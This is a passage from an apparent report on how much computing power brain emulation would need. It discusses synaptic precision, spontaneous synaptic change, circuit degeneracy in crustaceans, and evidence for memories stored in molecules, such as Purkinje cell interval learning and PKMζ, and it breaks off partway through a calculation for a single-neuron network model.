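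The block contained ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. The median coefficient of variation within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, so the two heads in a typical pair differed in volume by less than a fifth. Pairs of small synapses matched as closely as pairs of large ones. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39.

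The largest head in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps just wide enough for an ideal observer to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each step is then about 17 per cent larger than the one before, so

number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Recording which of 26 sizes a synapse has takes 4.7 bits.

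This method is sensitive to extreme cases. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, showed that adding one very large spine from an older study would raise the count to 39. When they sorted the spines into separate bins instead, the same spine raised the count only from 24 to 25. A synapse would store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but it stores 4.1 bits at the frequencies they observed. Their agreement with the earlier result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same block of tissue and only its ten pairs. The figure also varies with location and past stimulation. In another part of the hippocampus, Samavat (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)*, reported 10 distinct sizes, or 3 bits, half an hour after stimulation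 that strengthens synapses.

A weight with 26 levels is much finer than an on-off switch but coarse by the standards of computer arithmetic. The number of levels hardly affects the FLOP count, since adding a weight to a neuron's voltage takes one operation however many levels the weight has. It affects memory more. At 4.7 bits each, the weights of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would fill about 60 to 600 terabytes.

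### What a single spike can convey

A receiving neuron cannot detect such fine differences from one spike, because most spikes release no neurotransmitter at many synapses. If each spike causes a release with probability *p*, then *n* spikes cause *np* releases on average, with a coefficient of variation of √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). For one spike and a *p* of 0.2, this is 2, so the random variation is twice as large as the average effect. Bringing it down to the 0.083 that Bartol and colleagues measured takes

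*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × 0.083²)

spikes. The next table gives their results for a synapse that receives one spike per second, and adds the times for Carlsmith's lower rate of one every ten seconds.

| Chance of release per spike | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 0.1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 22 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 0.2 | 581 | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
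| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |

Bartol and colleagues made this calculation to explain how synapses could become so precise. The releases that drive a synapse's growth are just as noisy as the signals it passes on, so something must average them over at least these times. The team suggests CaMKII, the enzyme that calcium activates, because it adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. If that is right, the precision of synapses is evidence for an internal variable, though simulating it would take little computation. A program can keep a running average that decays between spikes, which takes about 12 FLOPs per spike if computing an exponential takes ten.

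A neuron also adds up the input from many synapses, so errors that all go the same way matter much more than random ones. Suppose that 1,000 synapses each receive one spike and release neurotransmitter with probability 0.2. They produce 200 releases on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Making one synapse 10 per cent more likely to release adds only 0.02 of a release on average. Random errors of 10 per cent in all 1,000 synapses typically shift the average total by less than one release, because they mostly cancel out. But if every synapse is 10 per cent too likely to release, the average total rises by 20, which is more than the standard deviation. A simulation can therefore work with fairly large random errors in its weights, but only with small errors that all go the same way, like the effects of the drugs in Hanson's example.

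Even random errors in the stored weights could eventually become detectable, because they stay the same each time the same spikes arrive, while the noise changes. In this example, averaging about 400 repetitions would reduce the noise enough for the errors to stand out. It is unclear whether anything in the brain, apart from the slow chemistry of learning, averages over so many repetitions.

### Synapses that change by themselves

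A synapse's size is also unstable. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, grew rat cortical neurons in dishes and labelled the scaffold protein PSD-95 with a fluorescent tag, whose brightness indicates a synapse's size. They photographed the synapses every 30 or 60 minutes for two days. In one set of experiments, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37 per cent of its mean size, about as much as synapses grow when researchers deliberately strengthen them. When Dvorkin and Ziv silenced the network with a toxin, synapse sizes still varied by 23 or 24 per cent.

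Dvorkin and Ziv then compared pairs of synapses to find out how much of the change came from activity. If two synapses shared an axon and a dendrite, their changes in size had a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was as low as 0.06 for synapses with different axons. Because of measurement error, even synapses that changed in perfect step would have reached only 0.78. The shares are therefore

due to the synapse's own history of activity: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 ≈ 0.36

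due to spontaneous change in the single synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 ≈ 0.56

The remaining 0.08 comes from processes that affect the whole cell. Dvorkin and Ziv round these shares to 40, 50 and 10 per cent, and think the true share for activity may be lower.

Dvorkin and Ziv also dispute how closely paired synapses match. In their cultures, the sizes of two synapses with the same axon and dendrite had a correlation of only 0.23. They found the same correlation for 124 pairs in Kasthuri and colleagues' 2015 reconstruction of mouse cortex. Bartol and colleagues had cited this reconstruction as support for their own result because its pairs were more alike than chance would predict. Both statements can be true, since a correlation of 0.23 is more than chance but means that one synapse's size predicts only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other's. Dvorkin and Ziv add that the volumes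 in Bartol's 17 pairs differed on average by a factor of about two. A few badly matched pairs can raise an average while leaving the median low, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The choice of pairs makes a large difference to the estimate of bits per synapse. Suppose that sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the correlation of 0.23 is the share of their variation that activity determines. A synapse's size then carries

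½ × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.23)) ≈ 0.2 bits

about its history, compared with 4.7 in the rat hippocampus. This is a rough calculation, and the hippocampus may really be more precise than the cortex. With 17 pairs on one side and a mixture of cultured and preserved tissue on the other, the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Individual synapses change size much more than the overall distribution of sizes does. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* (2009) and *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* (2014) both describe large synapses tending to shrink and small ones tending to grow, which keeps the distribution about the same. Since the brain keeps its skills despite these changes, it cannot depend for long on the exact size of each synapse. Dvorkin and Ziv suggest that several synapses often connect the same two neurons,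 and that learning involves so many synapses that their fluctuations average out. They cite an estimate that about 410,000 synapses take part when a mouse learns a new movement.

This suggests that random errors in measured synapse sizes might do no more harm to a copy of a particular brain than a couple of days of ordinary synaptic change. However, cultured neurons lack the chemical signals that mark important events in a living brain, and with those signals, learning might account for a larger share of the change. An average over many synapses could also hide a minority that stay stable and store the oldest memories.

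### What size leaves out

All these studies measure the visible weight of a synapse, or something closely related to it. An electron microscope image of preserved tissue shows membranes, vesicles and dense patches of protein, but not which proteins carry phosphate groups or which enzymes are active. Two spines with the same head volume could differ in both. Comparing pairs of synapses with the same history does not reveal such differences, because their internal variables should also be similar.

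Bartol and colleagues did find a sign that size is only part of a synapse's state. Within each pair, the necks that join the spines to the dendrite had closely matched diameters, although neck diameter was only weakly correlated with head volume across the whole sample. Activity therefore seems to set at least two properties of a spine, and the count of 26 sizes covers only one. Dvorkin and Ziv note that after strong stimulation, a spine's head grows first and its scaffold takes two or three hours to catch up. Two heads of the same size can therefore be at different stages of the same change.

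Samavat and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound that biochemical storage could raise. The 26 sizes fit the few dozen levels that the fastest variable in Benna and Fusi's chain needs, but they don't limit how many slower variables the chain could have.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Exact synaptic strengths would matter less if many combinations of them produced the same behaviour. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this on the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons control the stomach's muscles by producing the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order.

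The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving neuron's voltage. They also used five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, each with different numbers of the various ion channels. Trying every combination required 20,250,000 simulations.

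About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. A circuit passed if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, passed. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. In one group of 534 circuits, all 15 features were within 10 per cent of those of a chosen example, yet most of the synapses still ranged in strength from zero to the maximum.

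The seventh synapse had to stay weak. It exceeded 3 per cent of the maximum strength in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. About 98 per cent of the combinations failed. A synapse can have almost any strength only if the rest of the circuit suits it. If a scan measured each strength with a large independent error, the copy could easily end up with a combination that does not work, even though many others do.

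A database of models can show which circuits could work but not which ones animals have. Partly for this reason, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether Prinz and colleagues had shown that real circuits vary so much. Later measurements support a good deal of variation. Marder reported in a 2018 lecture, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, that many of the properties important to this circuit differ two- to sixfold between animals. More recent models show the same pattern. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of the 15 adjustable quantities spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range across a set of model circuits with very similar rhythms.

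A simulation may even need less precision for synapses than for the rest of the neuron. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the circuit with similar rhythms and randomly changed their properties by up to 100 per cent. In every model, the rhythm survived larger changes to the synapses than to the ion channels. Each model had 27 channel strengths but only seven synaptic ones, which might explain some of the difference. However, changing just two at a time gave the same result in the two models tested this way. The researchers caution that all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and that nobody has run a similar test on a model of the cortex or hippocampus.

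Producing a rhythm is also less demanding than storing memories, because any circuit with the right rhythm can drive the lobster's stomach, while a memory depends on the differences between one set of weights and another. The variety of circuits that can produce the same rhythm therefore doesn't show how precisely a copy of a particular person must reproduce that person's weights.

### Models with sloppy parameters

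Biologists have found the same kind of tolerance in models of chemical reactions inside cells. They call a model "sloppy" if its behaviour depends on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the others. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models and found this pattern in all of them (*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, 2007). The group had earlier found that a model of how cells respond to a growth factor could make good predictions even when the data left its individual parameters very uncertain.

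A simplified synapse shows how this happens. Suppose that it gains *a* receptors an hour and loses a fraction *b* of those it has. The number of receptors *R* then changes at the rate

*a* − *b* × *R*

and settles at *a*/*b*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, the synapse ends up with 100 receptors. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.2, it also ends up with 100. Someone who measured only the final number could work out the ratio of the two parameters but would learn nothing about either alone. The ratio is what modellers call a stiff combination, and changing both parameters together is a sloppy one.

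Sloppiness makes a model easier to fit to data but does not by itself make it faster to run. A program that simulates 2,000 reactions does the same arithmetic whether their speeds are exact or only roughly right. Sloppiness saves computing power only if someone uses it to build a smaller model. In the example, the program could use a constant 100 receptors instead of simulating the two reactions.

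This replacement works only while nothing disturbs the synapse. If an event removes half the receptors, the synapse with *b* = 0.1 recovers most of them in about ten hours and the one with *b* = 0.2 in about five, while the constant stays the same. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that the relevant mechanisms vary between experiments, so a model that fits one set of data can fail on another because it omits something that did not matter before.

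### Similar circuits under stress

Marder worries about the same thing in neurons. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) reports that she thinks many modellers average away details that let a nervous system pass smoothly from one way of operating to another, as when a person walks faster and then breaks into a run. If a model uses three kinds of ion channel to imitate a neuron that has eight, its behaviour can change abruptly where the real neuron's would change gradually. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap smooths these changes. A channel that seems redundant while an animal walks may therefore matter when the animal starts to run. Prinz and colleagues make a similar point about synapses. Some of their successful circuits contained synapses of zero strength, but other work suggests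 that the same synapses, when their strength is above zero, can keep the rhythm regular when the neurons behave chaotically.

Neurons that behave similarly at ordinary temperatures can respond differently to heat. The crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water that can vary between 8 and 24 degrees in a day. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace of the crab's pyloric rhythm and warmed them from 7 to 31 degrees. At moderate temperatures, the neurons behaved much as they did in the intact circuit. Above 23 degrees, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built several models that kept their rhythm as the temperature rose, although the contribution of each ion current changed.

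Human brains stay near 37 degrees, so a simulated person would never face the crab's temperature test. But people do get fevers, lose sleep, take medicines and go through puberty. Under the task-performance standard, a simulation could avoid most of these conditions, or handle them in any way that kept it working. A copy of a particular person should respond to them as the original would, and a model fitted only to data from that person's ordinary days might not.

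These caveats don't change the computing power needed by much. Simulating eight kinds of channel instead of three takes about 2.7 times as much work for the channels, whereas the main estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Marder's other objection could take more computing power to address. She says that fast and slow processes constantly influence each other, so a model can treat the slow ones as fixed only if the network is stationary, which it never quite is. But a program can update the slow processes less often and still let the two interact, as it can with the variables in Benna and Fusi's chain.

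Like Meister, who was discussing the hippocampus, Marder thinks nobody can tell which details of a circuit matter without knowing what the circuit is for. She studies the stomach circuit partly because she can see exactly when it works and when it fails.

### Broken proteins and missing power supplies

Some of the clearest evidence that synaptic proteins matter comes from medicine. Mutations in the gene SHANK3, which codes for a scaffold protein beneath the receptors, can cause autism and intellectual disability. Mutations in STXBP1, whose protein helps vesicles release their contents, can cause severe epilepsy in infancy. These disorders don't by themselves show that a simulation must include the proteins.

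But a simulation can leave out some proteins that a brain needs, such as ion pumps, just as a program that imitates a computer leaves out its power supply. A simulation of a healthy brain can give each synapse the right probability of releasing neurotransmitter without modeling the protein that makes release possible. Simulating a patient with the mutation would require different probabilities and perhaps different wiring, but possibly no additional equations.

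A mutation also acts throughout an animal's life. Many synaptic proteins help to build the brain, so a person who lacks one may have abnormal connections long before adulthood. A scan of the adult brain would record those connections. The harm from a mutation therefore combines the protein's effects on development and on present signalling, but only the effect on signalling bears directly on what a simulation of the adult must calculate.

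A mutation with no visible effect also doesn't prove that the protein it altered is unimportant, because proteins can overlap in function, as De Schutter described. Prinz and colleagues expect neural circuits to compensate for some mutations too. But this robustness has limits. *Canalization of neural dynamics by δ-protocadherins in the developing zebrafish optic tectum* (2026) points out that many genes raise the risk of developmental brain disorders, often by small and variable amounts.

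In the simple synapse with two reactions, the exact value of *b* does not affect the final number of receptors, as long as *a* changes in proportion. The cell still needs the reaction that removes receptors, because without it the synapse would keep gaining ten an hour without limit. Even so, a simulation may be able to replace that reaction with a fixed number. Studies like that of Prinz and colleagues mostly test whether exact values matter, because they vary the strength of a circuit's parts but keep the same equations. Mutations test whether the cell needs a reaction. Neither tests whether a simulation can replace the reaction with a fixed number, which determines how much computing power the simulation needs.

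### Replacing a protein's activity with a number

To test the third claim, researchers would have to remove a protein's ability to respond to events without removing its usual effect. They could compare normal animals with three altered groups: one without the protein, one with the protein's activity fixed at the normal average for each synapse, and one in which a computer controls the protein's activity using a simple rule based on recent spikes. The expected results differ among the three views of synaptic chemistry.

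| What happens to the protein's activity | If the protein is only upkeep | If a simple rule can summarise it | If its detailed chemistry matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Behaviour or learning fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed at its normal average | Normal | Fails | Fails |
| Controlled by a simple rule | Normal | Normal | Fails |

Only the last two rows distinguish the views, and mutation studies supply only the first. The third row also tests one particular rule, so if that rule fails, a slightly better one might still succeed.

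Physiologists already do something similar with ion channels. In a method called dynamic clamp, they block a channel with a drug while a computer calculates the missing current and injects it into the living neuron. Doing the same for an enzyme is much harder, because the computer would have to control its activity separately in thousands of spines. A first version could test whether the weight of a single synapse in a brain slice changes normally after many different spike patterns.

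The results would apply only to the conditions tested. Because circuits that look alike can respond differently to stress, the experiment should include heat, drugs and changes of activity, and last long enough to show slow failures of memory. A test relevant to copying individuals would also need a comparison in which every synapse receives the same average value instead of its own. If the animal then loses old memories but can still learn new ones, a simulation could use a fixed number for the protein, but a scan would have to measure that number at each synapse.

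## Whether memories are stored in molecules inside the cell

Most neuroscientists think a brain stores its long-term memories in its wiring, meaning which neurons connect and how strongly. A simulation with the right connections and synaptic weights would then have the memories too. Some researchers think neurons also store memories in molecules inside the cell, in a form that synaptic weights don't reflect. If so, a simulation would need to include those molecules to have those memories.

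On the standard account, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so the same input later sets off a different pattern of spikes. The best evidence comes from experiments that manipulate animals' memories. In 2012, a team used light to reactivate hippocampal neurons that had been active while a mouse formed a memory, and the mouse behaved as if it remembered. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists later experiments that erased selected memories, created artificial ones and linked separate ones. Activating a neuron would also set off any memory stored inside it, so experiments that erased particular synapses are better evidence for the standard account.

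### Gallistel's case for molecules

Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, argues that memory is full of facts and that a strengthened connection does not record a fact. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) gives the example of a brain that associates "JA" with "BP". Someone who knows only that the two go together cannot tell whether JA is a town near BP, a solvent for BP or BP's mother. If they also know that JA is BP's former wife, they can infer much more, such as that JA is not a town.

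Many facts that animals remember are quantities, such as distances, directions and durations. Gallistel thinks a theory of memory has to specify the code the brain uses to store them, just as biologists can specify the code that relates DNA to proteins. In an essay for Nautilus, he recalls asking roomfuls of colleagues how the brain might store a number in altered synapses. He writes that they "are stumped, or refuse to answer."

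Gallistel's main example is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of how far it has gone in each of two directions. At one millimetre per pace, a kilometre is a million paces, so he calculates that the ant's brain produces about two million distinguishable values in under an hour. He suggests that neurons write such values in strings of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Each nucleotide can be any of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits, and 11 of them are enough to distinguish two million values. Storing the ant's position this way would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, compared with about 100 million for sending a single spike and recycling its neurotransmitter.

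But RNA seems too slow for the running total itself. Cells add 10 to 100 nucleotides a second to a string, so writing 11 nucleotides takes at least a tenth of a second. An ant that covers a kilometre in an hour takes about 28 one-millimetre paces in a tenth of a second. It would need some faster memory, perhaps in the activity of its neurons, to add up the paces between one string and the next.

Gallistel's argument about facts also fails for language models, which store facts such as who married whom in their connection weights and can answer questions that follow from those facts. A single link between two items carries very little information, but a network has a great many links, so its weights can together store facts even if no single weight means anything by itself. This doesn't show that the brain stores facts the same way, and nobody can yet read a remembered distance from an animal's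 synapses or RNA.

In other experiments, memories did not depend on lasting changes in synaptic strength. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (2023) cites examples from sea slugs and the mammalian hippocampus. These are evidence against the idea that synaptic strengths store everything, but they don't by themselves support storage in molecules, since the pattern of connections might have held the memory.

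### A single cell that learns an interval

The strongest evidence for storage inside cells comes from a simple kind of learning. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone a fixed time before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink just before the puff is due. This learning takes place mainly in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time movements. Its Purkinje cells fire constantly, which holds back the neurons that would trigger a blink. After training, the Purkinje cells that control the eyelid briefly stop firing at the right moment after the tone, so the animal blinks.

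A Purkinje cell receives the tone signal through about 200,000 thin axons called parallel fibres, and the puff signal through a single climbing fibre. On the standard account, different parallel fibres become active at different times after the tone. The puff weakens the synapses that were active just before it, so the cell later falls silent at that time after the tone. The interval would therefore be stored as a pattern of weights across many synapses.

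Fredrik Johansson and colleagues at Lund University tested this by controlling the cell's input. Their 2014 paper, *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, describes experiments on ferrets whose forebrains they had removed under anaesthesia. They replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the parallel fibres, usually with 100 identical pulses a second, and replaced the puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre. All the stimulated parallel fibres received the same regular pulses, so no group of them was active only when the climbing fibre stimulation was due.

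The Purkinje cells learned to pause anyway. *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) reports on 23 trained cells, of which ten had learned an interval of 150 milliseconds, seven 200 and six 300. The team had recorded 19 of them before training, when the pulses either made them fire faster or had no effect. After training, the pause was deepest less than 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due. One cell that had learned a 200-millisecond interval was then trained at 350 and ended up pausing twice. Further tests narrowed down the source of the timing.

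| Test on trained cells | Result |
|---|---|
| Pulses lasting from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds | Pause keeps its trained timing |
| Drug that blocks input from neighbouring inhibitory neurons | Pause remains |
| Drug that blocks AMPA receptors | Pause remains |
| Drugs that block mGluR7, a slower glutamate receptor | Pause shrinks or disappears |
| Drug that blocks Kir3 potassium channels, which quiet the cell | Pause shrinks |

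The AMPA result is especially hard for the standard account to explain. Parallel fibres excite a Purkinje cell mainly through AMPA receptors, so blocking these receptors reduces the weights of the parallel fibre synapses to nearly zero, yet the cell still paused on time. The test with the inhibitory neurons is less conclusive, because in most of those experiments the team stimulated the ferret's forelimb, which leaves the usual network in place. They stimulated the parallel fibres directly in only a few.

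Johansson proposes that the first pulse causes certain proteins to change shape on a fixed schedule. When the climbing-fibre signal arrives, it acts on the shape they have reached and so selects the molecules that will time later pauses. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje cells*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) offer a different model, in which each synapse learns the interval for itself after a signal from mGluR7. Nobody has identified the molecule that stores the interval.

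Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the Lund recordings one trial at a time in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*. A single volley of spikes was enough to trigger the pause, and later volleys made no difference. The times at which the pause began and ended varied from trial to trial in proportion to the trained interval, with about the same relative variability as the timing of the animal's blinks. The re-analysis describes the effect more precisely, but it is not an independent replication because the recordings came from the same laboratory.

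A rival explanation is that the electrodes also sent spikes backwards along the parallel fibres to the cells they come from, which then produced the missing time signal. Johansson replies that this is very unlikely, because 8 pulses at 400 a second and 81 pulses at 100 a second would have to produce the same signal. This is a good reply, though it comes from the experimenter. Other researchers still treat the question as open. *Role of cerebellar cortex in associative learning and memory in guinea pigs* (2022) calls it controversial whether the cerebellum's outer layer can do the timing alone, and mentions patients with cerebellar degeneration who could still learn an interval of one second.

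The Lund experiments are nevertheless good evidence that a neuron can store a number somewhere other than in its weights. In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel uses them to argue that at least some memories are stored in molecules, which may well be true. The experiments are much weaker evidence for his view of memory in general, because a delay of a fifth of a second before a blink is far simpler than a name or a route home.

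### How a memory outlasts its molecules

Any theory that relies on proteins has to explain how they could store a memory for years when each one lasts only hours or days. If the proteins that marked a synapse survived for three days on average and the cell never replaced them, only about one in 22,000 would be left after a month. Francis Crick suggested in 1984 that a group of proteins bound to one another could preserve a mark if new molecules kept joining as old ones broke down.

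Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, found a pair of proteins that seems to work in this way. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses. Unlike CaMKII, it doesn't need a calcium signal to switch it on, because it lacks the part that would keep it inactive. KIBRA is a scaffold protein that anchors PKMζ at the synapses that were active during learning.

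The team strengthened one set of synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus and left another set alone. Three hours later, they added ζ-stat, a drug that stops the two proteins from binding. The strengthened synapses returned to their original strength and the others did not change. When the team washed the drug out, the lost strength did not return, although other synapses in the slice could now be strengthened as usual. So the binding appears to maintain the change rather than merely pass on the effect of some other record.

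Mice gave similar results. They learned to avoid the part of a slowly rotating arena where they received shocks, and a day later the team injected ζ-stat into the hippocampus. Two days after the injection, the mice had forgotten the place but could learn to avoid a new one as well as untreated mice. A second drug that blocks the binding in a different way erased the memory even four weeks after training, by which time the cells had replaced their PKMζ many times. Neither drug affected this memory in mice bred without PKMζ, which suggests that the drugs worked by blocking the binding rather than through a side effect.

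Researchers had long been puzzled that mice without PKMζ could form lasting memories. A 2026 study by the same group, *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, found that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over. When the team removed PKMζ from adult mice, the level of PKCι/λ rose to about four times normal. Mice that lacked both enzymes in the hippocampus learned to avoid the shocks within a session but did not remember the place from one day to the next. Some memories do not depend on PKMζ even in normal mice, since ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not affect their fear of a place where they had received shocks.

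*PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) explains how the group of proteins might renew itself. A single pair eventually separates, and its molecules then break down quickly. In a cluster of three or more pairs, the remaining molecules can hold the place of a lost one until a new one binds. Structures predicted with AlphaFold 3 suggest that the drug ζ-stat blocks the site where one pair joins another. In a test with five treated and five untreated mice, ζ-stat erased a four-week-old memory. Both results fit the theory, but nobody has yet observed the clusters at a synapse.

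### A stored fact or a steady weight

As far as these experiments show, KIBRA and PKMζ keep strong synapses strong. A computer needs no such upkeep, because a number in its memory stays the same until a program changes it. A simulation could therefore store the synaptic weight and leave out the renewal that maintains it. The results also support the standard account more than Gallistel's, because the same drugs that reverse the strengthening of synapses erase the memory.

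A weight alone would still miss whether a synapse's strengthening will last. In the 2026 study, the team strongly stimulated hippocampal slices with and without the two enzymes. Twenty minutes later, the synapses in both groups had strengthened by about the same amount. After three hours, only the slices with at least one of the enzymes were still above their starting strength. Whether the maintaining proteins are in place is therefore an internal variable. One bit per synapse might be enough to store it, because Hsieh and colleagues describe the synapse as switching between two stable states. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that comes to about 12 to 125 terabytes.

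No value of a synaptic weight makes a Purkinje cell wait 200 milliseconds and then pause. If Johansson is right, a model of the cell needs an additional number for the delay.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists on these questions between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published papers on the physical basis of memory and people who had presented work at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. Responses came from 33 of the memory specialists they reached (12.1 per cent) and 279 of the conference group (7.3 per cent). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

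A clear majority of respondents, 70.5 per cent, agreed with the standard account that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer, 45.6 per cent, agreed that one could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. A majority also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This can be consistent with the first answer, because someone might need to count a synapse's receptors to work out its strength.

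The survey also asked about a brain preserved with aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, and then stored at very low temperature. The median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so few were close to the median. The median estimate of the chance that a working emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memories was 40 per cent if researchers had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from the animal's cells while it was alive. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a human around 2125.

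With such low response rates, the people who answered may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have especially attracted enthusiasts for emulation. One of the three researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in whether preservation can succeed. The median answer on decoding memories was 30 per cent among memory specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some respondents who agreed with the standard account added that their answer was "wild speculation". The survey is better evidence of disagreement in the field than of which side is right.

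### Cheap to run and hard to read

Storing memories in molecules would add little to the computing power a simulation needs. The table covers three cases for a whole brain, with each interval stored in one byte. The last case is a generous version of Gallistel's proposal, in which every neuron holds a million 21-bit numbers and has 1,000 enzymes reading or writing them at 100 nucleotides a second.

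| What the molecules store | Assumed computation | Extra storage | Extra FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten intervals in every neuron | 1 FLOP per interval per millisecond | 1 terabyte | 1e15 |
| One interval at every synapse | 10 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 100 to 1,000 terabytes | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| A million numbers in every neuron | 1 FLOP per nucleotide | 260,000 terabytes | 1e16 |

All three stay below 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Even the last needs little computing power, because enzymes work slowly compared with computers, but it needs far more storage than the 60 to 600 terabytes that the synaptic weights would fill. These figures assume that a program can use the stored numbers directly. Simulating the reactions that read and write them would take much more computing power.

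Finding out what the numbers are could be far harder. In a living ferret, Johansson could learn a cell's interval by stimulating its input and timing the pause. In a preserved brain no cell fires, so researchers would have to work out the interval from the molecules, and nobody yet knows which ones to look at or how they represent time. Aldehydes probably hold most of the molecules in place, but an electron microscope image does not show their chemical state.

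Memories can survive a complete halt in brain activity, but this does little to show whether they are stored in molecules or in synapses. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) points to patients whose surgeons cool them until the brain's electrical activity stops, and who wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. Long-term memories therefore do not depend on continuous firing. They must be stored in something that lasts through the operation, and either a stable molecule or a synapse could do so.

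Under the task-performance standard, none of this reading is necessary, because a system can learn its own intervals and facts and store them in any form. In one cell that Gallistel and colleagues describe, the pause was almost complete after 600 trials, or two and a half hours of training at one trial every 15 seconds. A copy of a particular person could relearn the timing of a blink through similar training, and perhaps the timing of a piano piece with more practice. But it could not relearn a private conversation that nobody had written down, and if the only record was in molecules that the scan had missed, more computing power would not recover it.

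## How well models without synaptic chemistry reproduce neurons and small brains

One way to find out whether a simulation needs synaptic chemistry is to leave it out and see what fails. Researchers have built models of single neurons, the fruit fly's brain and the worm *C. elegans* with little or no synaptic chemistry. Some match experiments surprisingly well and others fail badly, though the reasons are often unclear.

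### Imitating one cortical neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. They trained networks to imitate an existing computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. The model divides the cell's dendrites into small compartments and calculates the voltage and ion currents in each. The team sent random spikes to the model's synapses, and the networks learned to predict whether the simulated cell would fire in each millisecond.

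They scored each network by the probability that it rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A network with a single hidden unit scored 0.997 at imitating a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. For the pyramidal cell, the team got a good fit, with a score of 0.991, only from a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

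Carlsmith estimated the computing power this network needs. If each layer takes 35 time steps into account, the number of multiplications per millisecond is

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

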